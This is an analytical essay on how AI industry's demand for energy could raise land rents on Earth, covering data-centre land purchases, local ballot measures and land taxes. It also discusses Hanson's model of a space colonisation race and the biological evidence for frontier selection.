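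Actual rents would stay below these ceilings as long as Earth had empty land. Nobody would pay $245,000 a year for a field in Iowa if a desert site could do the same job for almost nothing. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But if energy use doubled every year, cheap sites might soon run out.

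The size of space doesn't appear in the formula. *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* compares the resources of space to a vast reservoir on the far side of a mountain range, which is less useful to a thirsty person than a glass of water a metre away. Prices depend on the cost of getting one more unit, and someone has to pay for the launchers and factories first. Until firms have built them, owners on Earth won't face competition from 3.5-cent orbital power, even if everyone knows it is possible.

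### Who gains and who pays

Landowners would gain most if orbital power stayed expensive. Once good solar sites were scarce, electricity on the ground would sell for about the orbital price, however little it cost to produce, because AI firms would be willing to pay that much. If orbital power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $1,000, of which $700 would go to the owners of solar sites as rent. At 3.5 cents, the household would pay $350 and the owners would get $50 of it.

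Food prices would rise too, since farmers would have to match the solar firms' offers or give up their fields. A hectare of good American cropland yields about 11 tonnes of maize a year. To pay $17,500 in rent, a farmer would need roughly $1,550 more per tonne, and maize has mostly sold for less than $300 a tonne. Someone living on maize alone would eat about 250 kilograms a year and pay nearly $400 more for it. Most people in rich countries could afford that, but it would be over a third of the income of someone living on $3 a day. If rent reached the $245,000 ceiling, the extra cost would be about $5,600 a year.

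These figures are also upper limits, because farmers could move to cloudier land where solar panels generate less power, and AI research might raise crop yields or find ways to make food in factories. But the calculation shows why land could matter a lot to people who never think about it, even in a world full of cheap AI products.

Housing could become expensive before land does. Binder expects that when investors first rush to build robots and automated factories, they will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods will rise for a while. New homes would then cost more even where there was plenty of land.

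Owning a home would partly protect people from higher housing costs, but probably wouldn't make them rich. Trammell and Patel note that property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that most of a cheap house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Neither is much use to an AI firm. A suburban plot of a tenth of a hectare could earn at most $1,750 a year as a solar site if orbital power cost 3.5 cents, and its owner would have to live somewhere else.

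People without land could still do well if they owned shares in AI firms. But Trammell and Patel report that the richest tenth of American households own 93% of the public shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. In the past, a growing stock of capital tended to raise wages, because each new machine needed someone to run it. Full automation would remove that need, so Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital, especially those who start out rich and save the most.

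They take a similar point about countries from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and employing underused workers to operate them. Once machines no longer need workers, poor countries can't catch up this way, and each country's relative income depends mostly on how much capital it started with. Countries with valuable natural resources might do better. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But foreigners own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

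Trammell and Patel also give a reason to think the land problem could arrive late. Natural resources other than urban land now earn only about 5% of the world's income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, those countries' share of world income might not rise above 5% for a long time. But Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100% eventually, if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. If output doubled every year, that might take less than a decade.

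### What data-centre builders pay now

Data centre developers are already offering prices for land that farmers can't match. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a $15 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle is under construction, one farming family sold 173 acres for $10.2 million. According to Wisconsin Watch (2026), that was 17 times the land's estimated market value. The developers spent at least $125 million on 1,500 acres or more.

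The land accounts for less than 1% of the project's cost. At an interest rate of 5%, a year's delay on $15 billion of investment would cost $750 million, six times as much as the land, so it makes sense for a developer to overpay if that gets the project started sooner. Owners near a strong grid connection could often ask for much more without losing the buyer, but many don't know it.

Ryan Nowak sold 65 acres in Port Washington for $1.75 million, while a neighbour on the same road got $3.44 million for a house and 65 acres. Nowak says papers he signed before hiring a lawyer kept him from discussing offers with his neighbours. He now regrets selling, because the money wouldn't buy as much land as he gave up. Another seller, who negotiated alone, got more than three times his property's estimated value but wished he had waited.

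Sellers in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, did better by negotiating together. Ninety-six owners sold about 1,700 acres to the data-centre company QTS for more than $500 million, or nearly $300,000 an acre, according to Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*. Most of that account comes from the consultant who organized the deal, and the land is next to an Amazon data-centre site, so it would probably have been expensive anyway. One seller, who retired early on his share, thought the group got a better price by sticking together. The price was still only about a tenth of the $2.8 million an acre that today's cost of computing in orbit would allow, presumably because developers can still choose other sites on Earth.

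Data centres have had little visible effect on the average price of farmland. The US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026) shows cropland rising from $3,350 an acre in 2012 to $6,020 in 2026, but farmers are still the main buyers. Higher prices also divide farmers. AgriNews' *Economic Pulse* (2026) points out that the increase gives landowners more wealth to borrow against but makes it more expensive for others to buy or rent a farm.

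### Why some owners refuse

Many owners have turned down offers that would have made them rich. Ida Huddleston, 82, refused to sell her family's Kentucky farm to an unnamed company. *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) puts the offer at $26 million, while the Guardian put it at more than $33 million for 650 acres. At least five of her neighbours also refused, including one who could have named any price, according to *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* (Farm Policy News, 2026). Other owners have turned down more than $120,000 an acre, about 20 times the average price of cropland.

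These cases show that some people won't sell at any price they are likely to be offered. We can't tell from them how common such people are, because refusals make good news stories and sellers tend to keep quiet. The mayor of Port Washington said that sellers there feared becoming targets for opponents of the project. In Salem Township, the developer got 1,700 acres from 96 owners. A buyer who can choose among many districts also doesn't need everyone to agree.

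Attachment also has to last for generations to keep land out of AI industry. If 3% of the remaining owners or their heirs sold each year, and the land never came back, half of it would be gone after 23 years and less than a quarter would be left after 50. A commodity analyst writing for Barchart expects the heirs to many American farms to sell, because they have moved to better-paid jobs. He thinks they will sell cheaply to corporate farms, which could then resell the land to data-centre developers for the high price that the family refused.

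An owner can prevent this by giving up the right to develop the land. Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, turned down $15.7 million for 261 acres and sold the development rights for less than $2 million to a trust that will preserve the land (Fortune, 2026). He kept the farms, but neither he nor his heirs can sell them for a data centre. English landowners once used a legal device called entail to stop their heirs from selling family estates, but most Western countries abolished such arrangements one or two centuries ago. Trammell and Patel expect people to look for new ways to bind their heirs, because a family that spends its capital after full automation may never be able to earn it back.

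Taxes can force out owners who want to stay. At an interest rate of 5%, a hectare that could earn $17,500 a year from solar power would sell for about $350,000. A 1% property tax would be $3,500 a year, about nine times what tenants now pay to rent average American cropland. A family couldn't pay that by growing maize at today's prices. American states generally solve this problem for farmers by letting them pay tax on what their land is worth for farming. Someone with a small house on a valuable site may not get the same protection.

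Governments can also take land if they pay for it. The US Constitution allows this for public use if the owner receives just compensation, which courts usually set at the market price, with nothing extra for the owner's attachment to the land. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the city expected it to bring jobs and tax revenue. Many states then tightened their own rules. A government afraid of falling behind its rivals in AI could loosen them again, and a refusal like Huddleston's would no longer be enough to keep the land. Governments could also take land this way for a preserve, though they would have to pay the price that AI firms had set.

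### When to sell

High interest rates make it much harder to judge whether an offer is good. The price of a field is what buyers will pay today for all its future rent. If money invested in AI industry doubled every year, a hectare that earned $17,500 a year would sell for $17,500, compared with $350,000 at an interest rate of 5%. Rent due years from now would add very little to the price. A field that would earn $245,000 a year, with the first payment due in ten years, would be worth about $480 now. Land could therefore stay cheap until shortly before AI firms needed it.

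An owner who sold that field for $480 and invested the money at the same rate would do as well as one who waited. An owner who spent the money would have given up an income of $245,000 a year for $480. Investing it well might be difficult. Trammell and Patel think the fastest-growing firms will often be private ones that small investors can't buy into. One of their readers argued that people would lose most of their capital anyway, because AIs would know much more than they did about which new kinds of capital were worth owning. Land has an advantage, since its owner doesn't have to guess which firm will need it. But the owner still needs a government that will enforce the title and keep taxes low enough to pay.

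### Sharing the rent

People who own no land could get a share of its rent through a tax. Trammell and Patel note that taxing land doesn't reduce the supply, and that landlords can't move their land abroad. Owners of machines can escape a tax by building elsewhere, and new technology may let them build in international waters or in space. The rent limits how high a land tax can go, because nobody will want to own a site if the tax is higher than the rent.

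Cheaper orbital power lowers that limit. Suppose AI firms rent a tenth of Earth's land for solar power, at the highest rent in the earlier example, and governments divide all the proceeds equally among everyone on Earth. Each person would get about $45,000 a year if orbital power costs 10 cents, but about $3,200 if it costs 3.5 cents. Both figures are only illustrations, since few governments would tax away all the rent or share it with foreigners.

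The effect of cheap space on landless people therefore depends on who gets the rent. If private owners keep it, cheap space helps everyone else by making power and food less expensive. If people share it equally, they might be better off if space stayed expensive, because as a group they would sell far more energy to AI firms than they bought for themselves. Sharing the rent would require governments to collect the tax, which would be difficult if the firms had become more powerful than the governments.

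### Power bills and local votes

For now, data centres affect people without land to sell mostly through their electricity bills. They compete with households for power, and they may need new lines and power stations that utilities charge to all their customers. The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, calculated that households in the state paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than the year before (Fortune, 2025). This figure doesn't show how much of the increase data centres caused, because other costs can also raise bills. Virginia residents worry that they will have to pay for the lines and power stations that the largest data centres need.

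Neighbours can also lose when a landowner sells. Some people near the Port Washington site live too far away to have received an offer, but close enough to worry about pollution and their home values. They have no say in the sale, but they can vote in local elections. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

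*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters chose the side that favoured limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 votes. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry. Grove City, also in Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal for extra reviews.

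Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists voters' worries about water, electricity, noise and how much land data centres use, as well as benefits such as the jobs and tax revenue they can bring. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also describes anger over utility costs and pollution.

The 41 places aren't a fair sample of the country, since people usually organize a vote where opposition is already strong. Nine of the 40 votes were also non-binding. But opposition seems to extend well beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

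A local ban protects neighbours by limiting landowners' choice. An owner who would sell for $60,000 an acre may have to accept a farmer's offer of $6,000. The ban also moves some of the demand elsewhere. In Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land*, a former farm bureau chief who has offered developers his own land argues that a blocked $6.3 billion project will simply go to willing neighbours.

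If enough places refused, developers would have to pay more for the remaining sites, and orbit would become more attractive. A commenter on the space colonization post called this the price of the "social license to operate", the approval a mine needs from residents and governments. The commenter expects this price to rise as more of the world gets richer, until mining in space costs less than getting through years of paperwork on Earth. In the earlier example, if permits and local opposition added half a cent per kilowatt-hour on the ground, Earth would lose its whole advantage over orbital power at 3.5 cents. If orbital power still cost 10 cents, the same half cent would cut the highest rent by only 7%, and firms would have good reason to keep looking for towns that would let them build.

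## Hanson's model of a colonization race

Robin Hanson modelled a race to colonize space and found that the fastest colonists stay at home until growth there begins to slow. This suggests that such a race might not draw AI industry off Earth long before the planet fills up, even though most sites in space are unclaimed and firms might fear that rivals will reach them first and keep them.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Some writers had assumed that civilizations fill all the space they can reach. Others, such as the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, thought that only peaceful civilizations with no urge to expand would survive long enough to travel far. Hanson tried to avoid guessing what aliens want. He argued that if colonists vary enough and spread for long enough, those who spread fastest will be in front,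 whatever the rest prefer.

The paper has had little formal review. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) wrote that the astronomy journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit it, and he still cited it as a working paper in 2008.

### Seeds and oases

In the model, an oasis is a concentrated supply of resources, such as a star system, surrounded by nearly empty space. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis, builds up a colony there and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. A seed can try to land only once. Technology has stopped improving, and nothing travels faster than light.

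Hanson also assumes that colonists have varied aims, are free to act on them, and have been spreading for many generations. These assumptions lead to frontier selection, in which the fastest colonists come to make up the leading edge. Suppose most colonists advance at 49% of the speed of light, including stops, and a few advance at 50%. After 10,000 years the few are 100 light-years ahead. Every oasis they reach is empty, and the slower majority can't affect what happens there.

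The process doesn't require most people to want to expand. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, points out that imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but competing peoples, such as the Europeans, eventually explored in its place.

### Why only one seed survives

Hanson measures a colony's success by its growth factor, the number of seeds it can expect to deliver safely to the next region:

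G = R ÷ (C × A)

R is the resources the colony has at launch, after accounting for the launch equipment. C is the resources one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. If a colony has enough resources to launch 100,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survives, G is 100.

A colony like that could go faster by launching sooner with fewer seeds, or by aiming farther away and losing more of them on the way. It would have fewer surviving offspring, but they would be ahead of everyone else's. Their descendants could make the same trade again, and the colonists in front would keep giving up survivors for speed until G fell to 1, below which they would die out.

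The leading edge therefore settles on whatever plan gives the highest value of

average speed = distance flown ÷ (time at the oasis + time in flight)

while keeping G at 1. Whether a colony sends out ten seeds or ten trillion, an average of one lives to found a new colony. Many plants reproduce in a similar way, scattering thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to replace its parent.

### When the fastest colonists leave

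A colony that waits longer at an oasis leaves later but can send more seeds. Suppose half of the seeds still in flight fail in every light-year. Each time a colony doubles its number of seeds, it can aim one light-year farther and still expect one survivor. The table shows an invented colony that needs 20 years before it can send its first seed. The number it can send doubles every year for the next 20 years, and then growth slows. The seeds fly at half the speed of light.

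| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance flown | Years in flight | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 10 light-years | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 1 million | 20 light-years | 40 | 25% |
| 50 | 8 million | 23 light-years | 46 | 24% |
| 60 | 17 million | 24 light-years | 48 | 22% |

The colony does best to leave after 40 years, just as its growth slows. If it left after 30, it would miss ten years of growth that could have doubled its range. If it stayed for 50, it would wait another decade to gain only three light-years.

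Waiting raises the average speed whenever the colony is growing faster than its average rate since landing. The colony's slow start keeps that average growth rate low, so waiting keeps helping as long as growth is steady. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds face the same risk of failure in every light-year, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until growth at home, after subtracting launch costs, has begun to slow.

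The same assumptions make tougher seeds extremely valuable. In the table, a 20-light-year flight requires a million ordinary seeds. If seeds of a tougher design lost only half their number every two light-years, about a thousand would be enough, so colonists would pay up to a thousand times as much for each one.

### What a year's delay is worth

Most colonists are a little behind the leading edge, where someone else may already have landed by the time a late seed arrives. In Hanson's model, these colonists should put everything into growth at home until the growth rate falls to the rate at which a seed loses value by arriving later. Then they should spend nearly everything on seeds.

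Suppose a colony's capital grows by 69% a year, compounded continuously, so that it doubles annually, and a seed loses 5% of its value for each year's delay. A colony that could launch 1,000 seeds today could launch 2,000 next year, which would be worth about as much as 1,900 launched today. The colony gains by waiting until its growth rate falls to 5%, when the extra seeds only just make up for the delay.

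By then the home oasis may be nearly used up. If growth slows in proportion to the share of resources in use, the growth rate falls from 69% to 5% when that share reaches about 93%. People who owned part of the home oasis would feel nearly all the pressure before the colonists left.

In Hanson's model, a steady wave of colonization keeps its shape as it moves outward, and its colonists launch seeds only when growth at their oasis is slowing. He suggests that if the first colonists from Earth behaved the same way, they wouldn't leave the solar system in large numbers until economic growth here had begun to slow.

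A different calculation also favours building up resources close to home. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines a rich group and a poor group racing to a destination 200 light-years away. The rich group leaves at once at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after about 240 years. The poor group can manage only 55%, which would take about 360 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby space, it can fly fast enough to arrive after 214 years. To win, it must gather for between seven and 40 years. The rich group could also have gathered resources before leaving.

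Sandberg also argues that a weaker group may do better to launch early and in secret, because if everyone waits until technology stops improving, the group with the most resources wins.

### How people at home lose control

Hanson argued in his 2008 chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, that people at home can control early colonists only while the home economy is growing quickly enough to send a stronger force after them.

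Sandberg's rule for when a later ship wins shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose rebels leave at 10% of the speed of light for a star 10 light-years away, a trip of 100 years. If engineers at home can build a ship twice as fast, it can leave nearly 50 years later and still arrive first. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after only ten years, so it could easily send a much stronger force than the rebels had.

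The advantage disappears when growth and innovation slow down. If both sides have the same top speed, the pursuers can't make up even a day's head start. Distant colonists can also dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably. The same slowdown at home gives colonists the most reason to leave, so governments could lose the ability to limit the race at about the time colonists most want to go.

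Hanson claims only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He expects his conclusions to fail if a strong, stable government keeps colonists alike for that whole time.

In a later post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonies beyond some manageable distance. It might use its power to limit population growth or economic competition, and a single independent colony could eventually undo those limits. One reader doubted that anyone could enforce such a ban forever, since thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea.

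Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a less drastic rule. Every craft leaving the solar system would carry an AI strong enough to overpower any colony that seized other people's territory. The AI would also stop new craft from leaving a colony without a copy of itself. Launches might have to wait until people had agreed on the AI's rules. But a fault shared by all the copies could endanger every colony, and a bad set of rules might last indefinitely.

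Banning expansion beyond the solar system, or delaying it for a long time, would not make Earth much more crowded, because other stars are too far away to absorb the growth of an industry that doubles every few years.

### The price of going faster

Hanson's title suggests that racers would burn up most of what they find. Part of this worry is that they would keep spending energy to go slightly faster than their rivals. Near the speed of light, though, extra speed is expensive and saves little time. The energy needed to accelerate a mass m to speed v is

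energy = mc² × (1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram, compared with 50% | Years to travel 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 |
| 90% | 8 | 111 |
| 99% | 39 | 101 |
| 99.9% | 138 | 100.1 |

Increasing a seed's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times the energy and shortens a century-long trip by 11 months. If the seed has to carry fuel to slow down on arrival, even a perfect rocket would have to be about three times as heavy at launch as one for the slower trip, so the total energy rises about elevenfold.

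Gas and dust between the stars also limit speed. Sandberg calculates that at 87% of the speed of light, a seed flying through ordinary interstellar gas would receive 46 kilowatts of radiation per square metre on its front, about 34 times the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun. A single grain of dust could break up a small seed. He finds that colonists could reach the highest practical speeds with a very small part of the resources available to them.

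The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* is much more pessimistic. It describes hypothetical craft that collect matter as they fly, build copies of themselves from some of it and burn the rest as fuel. Each craft races its rivals to new matter, and together they might use up most of the resources in their path. A reader replied that craft already moving at 99% of the speed of light would gain very little by going faster, and that detours would matter more. The arithmetic supports this, since a detour that made the trip 1% longer would cancel the gain from speeding up to 99.9%.

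Colonists who can't go any faster can still send more seeds. Sandberg accepts that rivals at the speed limit might treat seeds like lottery tickets, and that enough seeds could use up any amount of resources. In a standard economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so half of that value is lost, while ten equal rivals together spend 90% of it.

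This example shows that a race could be very wasteful, but not that an interstellar race would be. Hanson's papers don't estimate what share of resources the colonists would waste, and Forethought calls the amount "pretty unclear". His result about timing is more reliable because it doesn't require colonists to travel near the speed of light.

### From Earth into the solar system

A head start may matter more in the first move off Earth than in Hanson's race, which could change the timing. In his model, colonies grow fast but nearly all their seeds die, so those at the leading edge don't increase in number from one generation to the next, and a year's head start can be worth as little as 5%. Spacecraft sent to the Moon usually arrive, and if a factory there could copy itself every year, starting a year late would leave its owner with half as much industry at any later date, until space or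 materials ran short.

An AI firm choosing between Earth and the Moon would therefore compare growth rates in each place, like the investors discussed earlier. If industry doubled every year on Earth but only every two years on the Moon, the firm should wait until Earth's growth rate had halved before building on the Moon. Under the earlier assumption about how growth slows, that would happen when half of Earth's capacity was in use, rather than 93%.

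Earth would then still come under pressure before most of the industry left, though less pressure than in Hanson's model. This result depends on the guess that industry will grow more slowly off Earth, at least at first.

Industry in the solar system can also trade with Earth, whereas a colony at a distant star couldn't send back anything useful for many years. A data centre in orbit can earn money from its first day by answering questions for people on the ground, so its owner doesn't have to choose between Earth and space. Firms are already planning such data centres even though growth on Earth hasn't slowed overall. This is consistent with Hanson's reasoning, because the firms are partly trying to avoid shortages of power and permits that slow their own growth.

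Governments and firms might also launch a few machines early to occupy the best sites before their rivals do. Hanson's rule treats every seed launched at the same time as equally valuable, but the first machine to reach a sunny ridge near the Moon's south pole might be worth far more than the thousandth. Early launches would do little for people on Earth, because a firm can hold a site with a small outpost while nearly all its industry keeps growing at home.

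Selection also takes many generations, so it will not have shaped the first people to build industry off Earth, who will be whoever has the money and a reason to go. Hanson says a model of this early stage should allow for improving technology and for colonists who dislike risk. Both would probably be further reasons to wait, since later machines would be better and early ones more likely to fail. Even between the stars, selection would be weak if a single launch could reach most of the galaxy. Hanson assumes long flights fail too often for that, so colonists have to stop and rebuild along the way.

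Distance is much less of an obstacle to enforcing laws inside the solar system. A radio signal from Neptune reaches Earth in about four hours, and governments could see a large new factory and send ships after its owners within months or years. They could enforce claims to asteroids and sunlight, which Hanson assumes is impossible between the stars. But his argument about control also requires the people at home to stay stronger than those who leave. In the earlier example, off-world industry started at a thousandth the size of Earth's but doubled twice as fast, and caught up in ten years. After that, Earth might not be able to enforce its laws there.

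## What the race leaves behind

If the fastest colonists set off for other stars, the people who stayed on Earth might welcome their departure, because colonists many light-years away would have no use for Earth's land. But this would ease the pressure on land only if the colonists left behind something worth having and nobody else took their place.

### A burnt-over region or a settled one

Hanson describes two ways a region might look long after the front has passed through it. In one, all the colonists who fall behind still want only to catch up, so they take whatever lets them grow quickly, turn it into seeds and leave. They leave behind empty colonies, the wreckage of failed seeds and any resources too slow to be worth using. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the tree trunks.

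A reader asked Hanson in 1999 what settlers could use up, since they wouldn't destroy atoms. He answered that they would use up whatever helps a new seed grow fast. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for example, the wave of settlers would leave behind star systems with plenty of asteroids and few comets.

In the other outcome, a few colonists give up the race and stay where they are. Hanson thinks this is likely and would change the region from "dead and empty to lively and full". If some colonists stayed at every oasis, they would soon develop them all. If they stayed at only a few, those few could later send seeds to the deserted oases nearby.

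A racing colony loses very little ground by leaving some of its members behind. In the earlier example, half the remaining seeds fail in each light-year, and a colony launches a million seeds at a target 20 light-years away. If it keeps 1% of its resources for those who stay, it can launch only 990,000 seeds and has to choose a target about 0.015 light-years closer. If every generation does the same, then after 10,000 years its descendants have travelled about 2,500 light-years, less than one light-year behind colonists who kept nothing back.

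In his 1998 paper, Hanson finds that even a colony that cares only about launching seeds may keep some machinery at home. This happens if the penalty for a late arrival shrinks over time. The share it keeps is

K/R = p ÷ q

where K is the machinery it keeps, R is the resources it has used so far, p is the fraction by which the penalty shrinks each year, and q is 100 times the drop in the growth rate when R rises by 1%. In the earlier example of a colony that waits until its growth rate has fallen to 5%, q is about 0.64. If the penalty shrinks by a hundredth of itself each year, the colony keeps about 1.6%.

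Leaving settlers behind barely hurts colonists' chances in the race, so the race does little to determine what those settlers are like. Hanson expects their habits to be somewhat arbitrary. He also thinks the first settlers at an oasis could hold it indefinitely, because an invasion across interstellar space would take more resources than the oasis was worth. The character of a whole region might then depend for a very long time on which racer happened to leave settlers there.

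Slower waves could follow the first. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the same mailing list, suggested in 1999 that a second wave might specialize in living on the leftovers, since the stars and big planets would still be there. Hanson agreed and added that there might be a third and a fourth. He expected long-lasting life to fill everything eventually, though more slowly than a simple analysis would suggest. He notes in his paper that a wave with less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume. This limit would do little to protect Earth, because a slower wave that also started here would still cover the region around the Sun, even if it moved a tenth as fast and reached only a thousandth of the volume.

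### Whether the interior could stay untouched

When Hanson presented his model in March 1998, someone posting to the list suggested that neighbouring colonists with a common ancestor might respect each other's claims and fight over property only where their region met another. Hanson replied that each region would still have to hurry to avoid falling behind its neighbours. Wei Dai (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders. If each region concentrated its resources there, the interior might stay "relatively untouched", which could explain why astronomers haven't seen a colonization wave.

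In a reply, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, though he said someone would have to work out a model to be sure. He preferred his own explanation, that a wave may have passed this way without staying long enough to build anything visible.

Distance gives Dai's idea some support. Suppose the front is 1,000 light-years away and moving outward at half the speed of light. A ship leaving the interior at 90% of the speed of light would take 2,500 years to catch up. Resources that far back are almost useless to the racers, so they have little reason to keep stripping the interior once the front is well past it.

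But other colonists could still want those resources. Dai's interior would stay untouched only if nobody living there wanted to grow, or if someone stopped those who did. It would in effect be an enormous preserve, and it would need the same kind of enforcement as one on Earth.

### How little a race might use up

The burnt-over outcome also depends on how much the racers need. Carl Shulman, who expects heat to limit energy use on Earth, compared two imaginary civilizations in 2012. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy and interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could wait until they reached the most distant galaxies within range before spending much on good lives.

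The Eudaimonians' craft would have to carry extra instructions for what to do after the race. He suggested that these might slow a craft by only a trillionth, which would leave it a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years. In an endless universe, the Locusts would still eventually get around them. In ours, the expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race would end long before such a small difference mattered. Computers can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the Eudaimonians' aims need not drift over generations as genes do.

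By the same reasoning, an instruction to leave Earth's landowners alone would add almost nothing to a craft's weight, but obeying it might slow growth before launch. Shulman's Eudaimonians race nearly as hard as the Locusts at first and differ from them mainly in what they do later. The Eudaimonians would use resources near home if that made them noticeably faster.

Sandberg's analysis suggests that racers wouldn't need to take much from home. By his formulas, sending a 500-tonne craft to each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars at 96% of the speed of light would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a year. Together, the craft would have less than a millionth of Mercury's mass. But Sandberg warns that colonists could waste a great deal if they lost contact with each other before agreeing on good ground rules.

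In the forum thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Ryan Greenblatt also guesses that racers would burn only a small fraction of their resources even if they never reached an agreement. He says he isn't very confident and hasn't looked into it seriously.

Long flights would also give selection fewer generations to work. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes only two, because it sends craft from the solar system straight to every reachable galaxy, and from there to the stars inside each one. Colonists who crossed our galaxy in hops of 20 light-years would need about 5,000 generations. If a faster strain left 1% more descendants at the front in each generation, its numbers relative to the rest would rise by 2% after two generations and about 20,000-fold after 1,000.

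Whether the front ends up full of Locusts therefore depends a lot on how far one craft can fly. That range matters less for Earth, because both designs begin with a large industry in the solar system, and neither gives everyone in that industry a reason to leave.

### Frontier selection in living things

Biologists have observed frontier selection. In 1935 officials released cane toads in Queensland, Australia, to eat beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads spread by about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, but by more than 50 kilometres a year in the early 2000s.

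Phillips and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, measured toads near Darwin as the invasion front arrived. Toads with longer legs moved farther and arrived earlier, and toads from populations well behind the front had shorter legs. In a later experiment, Phillips and other researchers took toads from different places and raised their offspring under the same conditions. Offspring of toads from the front travelled farther, so at least part of the difference was inherited. Terrain and climate along the way may still explain some of the invasion's acceleration.

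Racing has damaged the toads' bodies. Researchers found spinal arthritis in about a tenth of the large adults near the front. This fits fairly well with Hanson's picture of a hard life at the leading edge, where colonists sacrifice almost everything else for speed.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of evolution from those of landscape. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) let populations of thale cress, a small weed, spread for six generations (*Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*). They let some populations evolve and prevented evolution in others by replacing the plants' offspring with a random mix of the original types. The evolving populations spread 11% farther than the others over continuous ground, and 200% farther where the gaps between patches were largest.

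Ochocki and Miller ran a similar test with bean beetles in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (2017). In half the invasions, they shuffled the beetles among patches each generation so fast beetles couldn't collect at the front. After ten generations, the unshuffled invasions had spread 8.9% farther.

These experiments support Hanson's mechanism, and the plant results suggest that it is stronger when colonists must cross wide gaps, as they would between stars. The experiments also show that selection can have a measurable effect within ten generations. But over continuous ground the gain was only about a tenth, and a two-generation plan like Armstrong and Sandberg's would leave less time for selection.

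The best evidence on people comes from Quebec. *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage to be on an expanding wave front* (Moreau et al., 2011) uses parish records to reconstruct the family trees of more than a million people between 1686 and 1960, as settlers spread into the Saguenay and Lac-Saint-Jean region. Most of the region's present population descends from people who lived on or near the front of settlement. Women on the front had about 15% more children than women in the older settlements, and about 20% more children who went on to marry.

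A family line that kept a 20% advantage for nine generations, roughly the length of the study, would end up with about five times as many descendants as one without it. The number of children who married also tended to run in families on the front, but not in the older settlements. Moreau and colleagues took this as a sign that the trait was evolving. However, daughters can inherit customs and access to land as well as genes, and these influences can't easily be separated using genealogies alone. The free land probably helped couples marry young, whatever they had inherited.

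### What happens behind the front

The fastest movers did not leave an empty interior in any of these cases. Cane toads still live in Queensland, where their invasion began. *Rapid shifts in dispersal behavior on an expanding range edge* (Lindström et al., 2013) reports radio tracking of toads in northern Australia as the front arrived and for several years afterwards. The later toads travelled less. Slower toads had caught up, and being first no longer gave much advantage. In Quebec, too, the older parishes remained populated while some of their children moved to the front.

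Willingness to travel and a tendency to multiply are separate traits, so those who multiply fastest may stay behind when the best travellers leave. Hudson and colleagues (2015), in *Virgins in the vanguard*, found that female toads at the front bred less often than females in long-occupied areas. Quebec had the opposite pattern, with larger families on the front.

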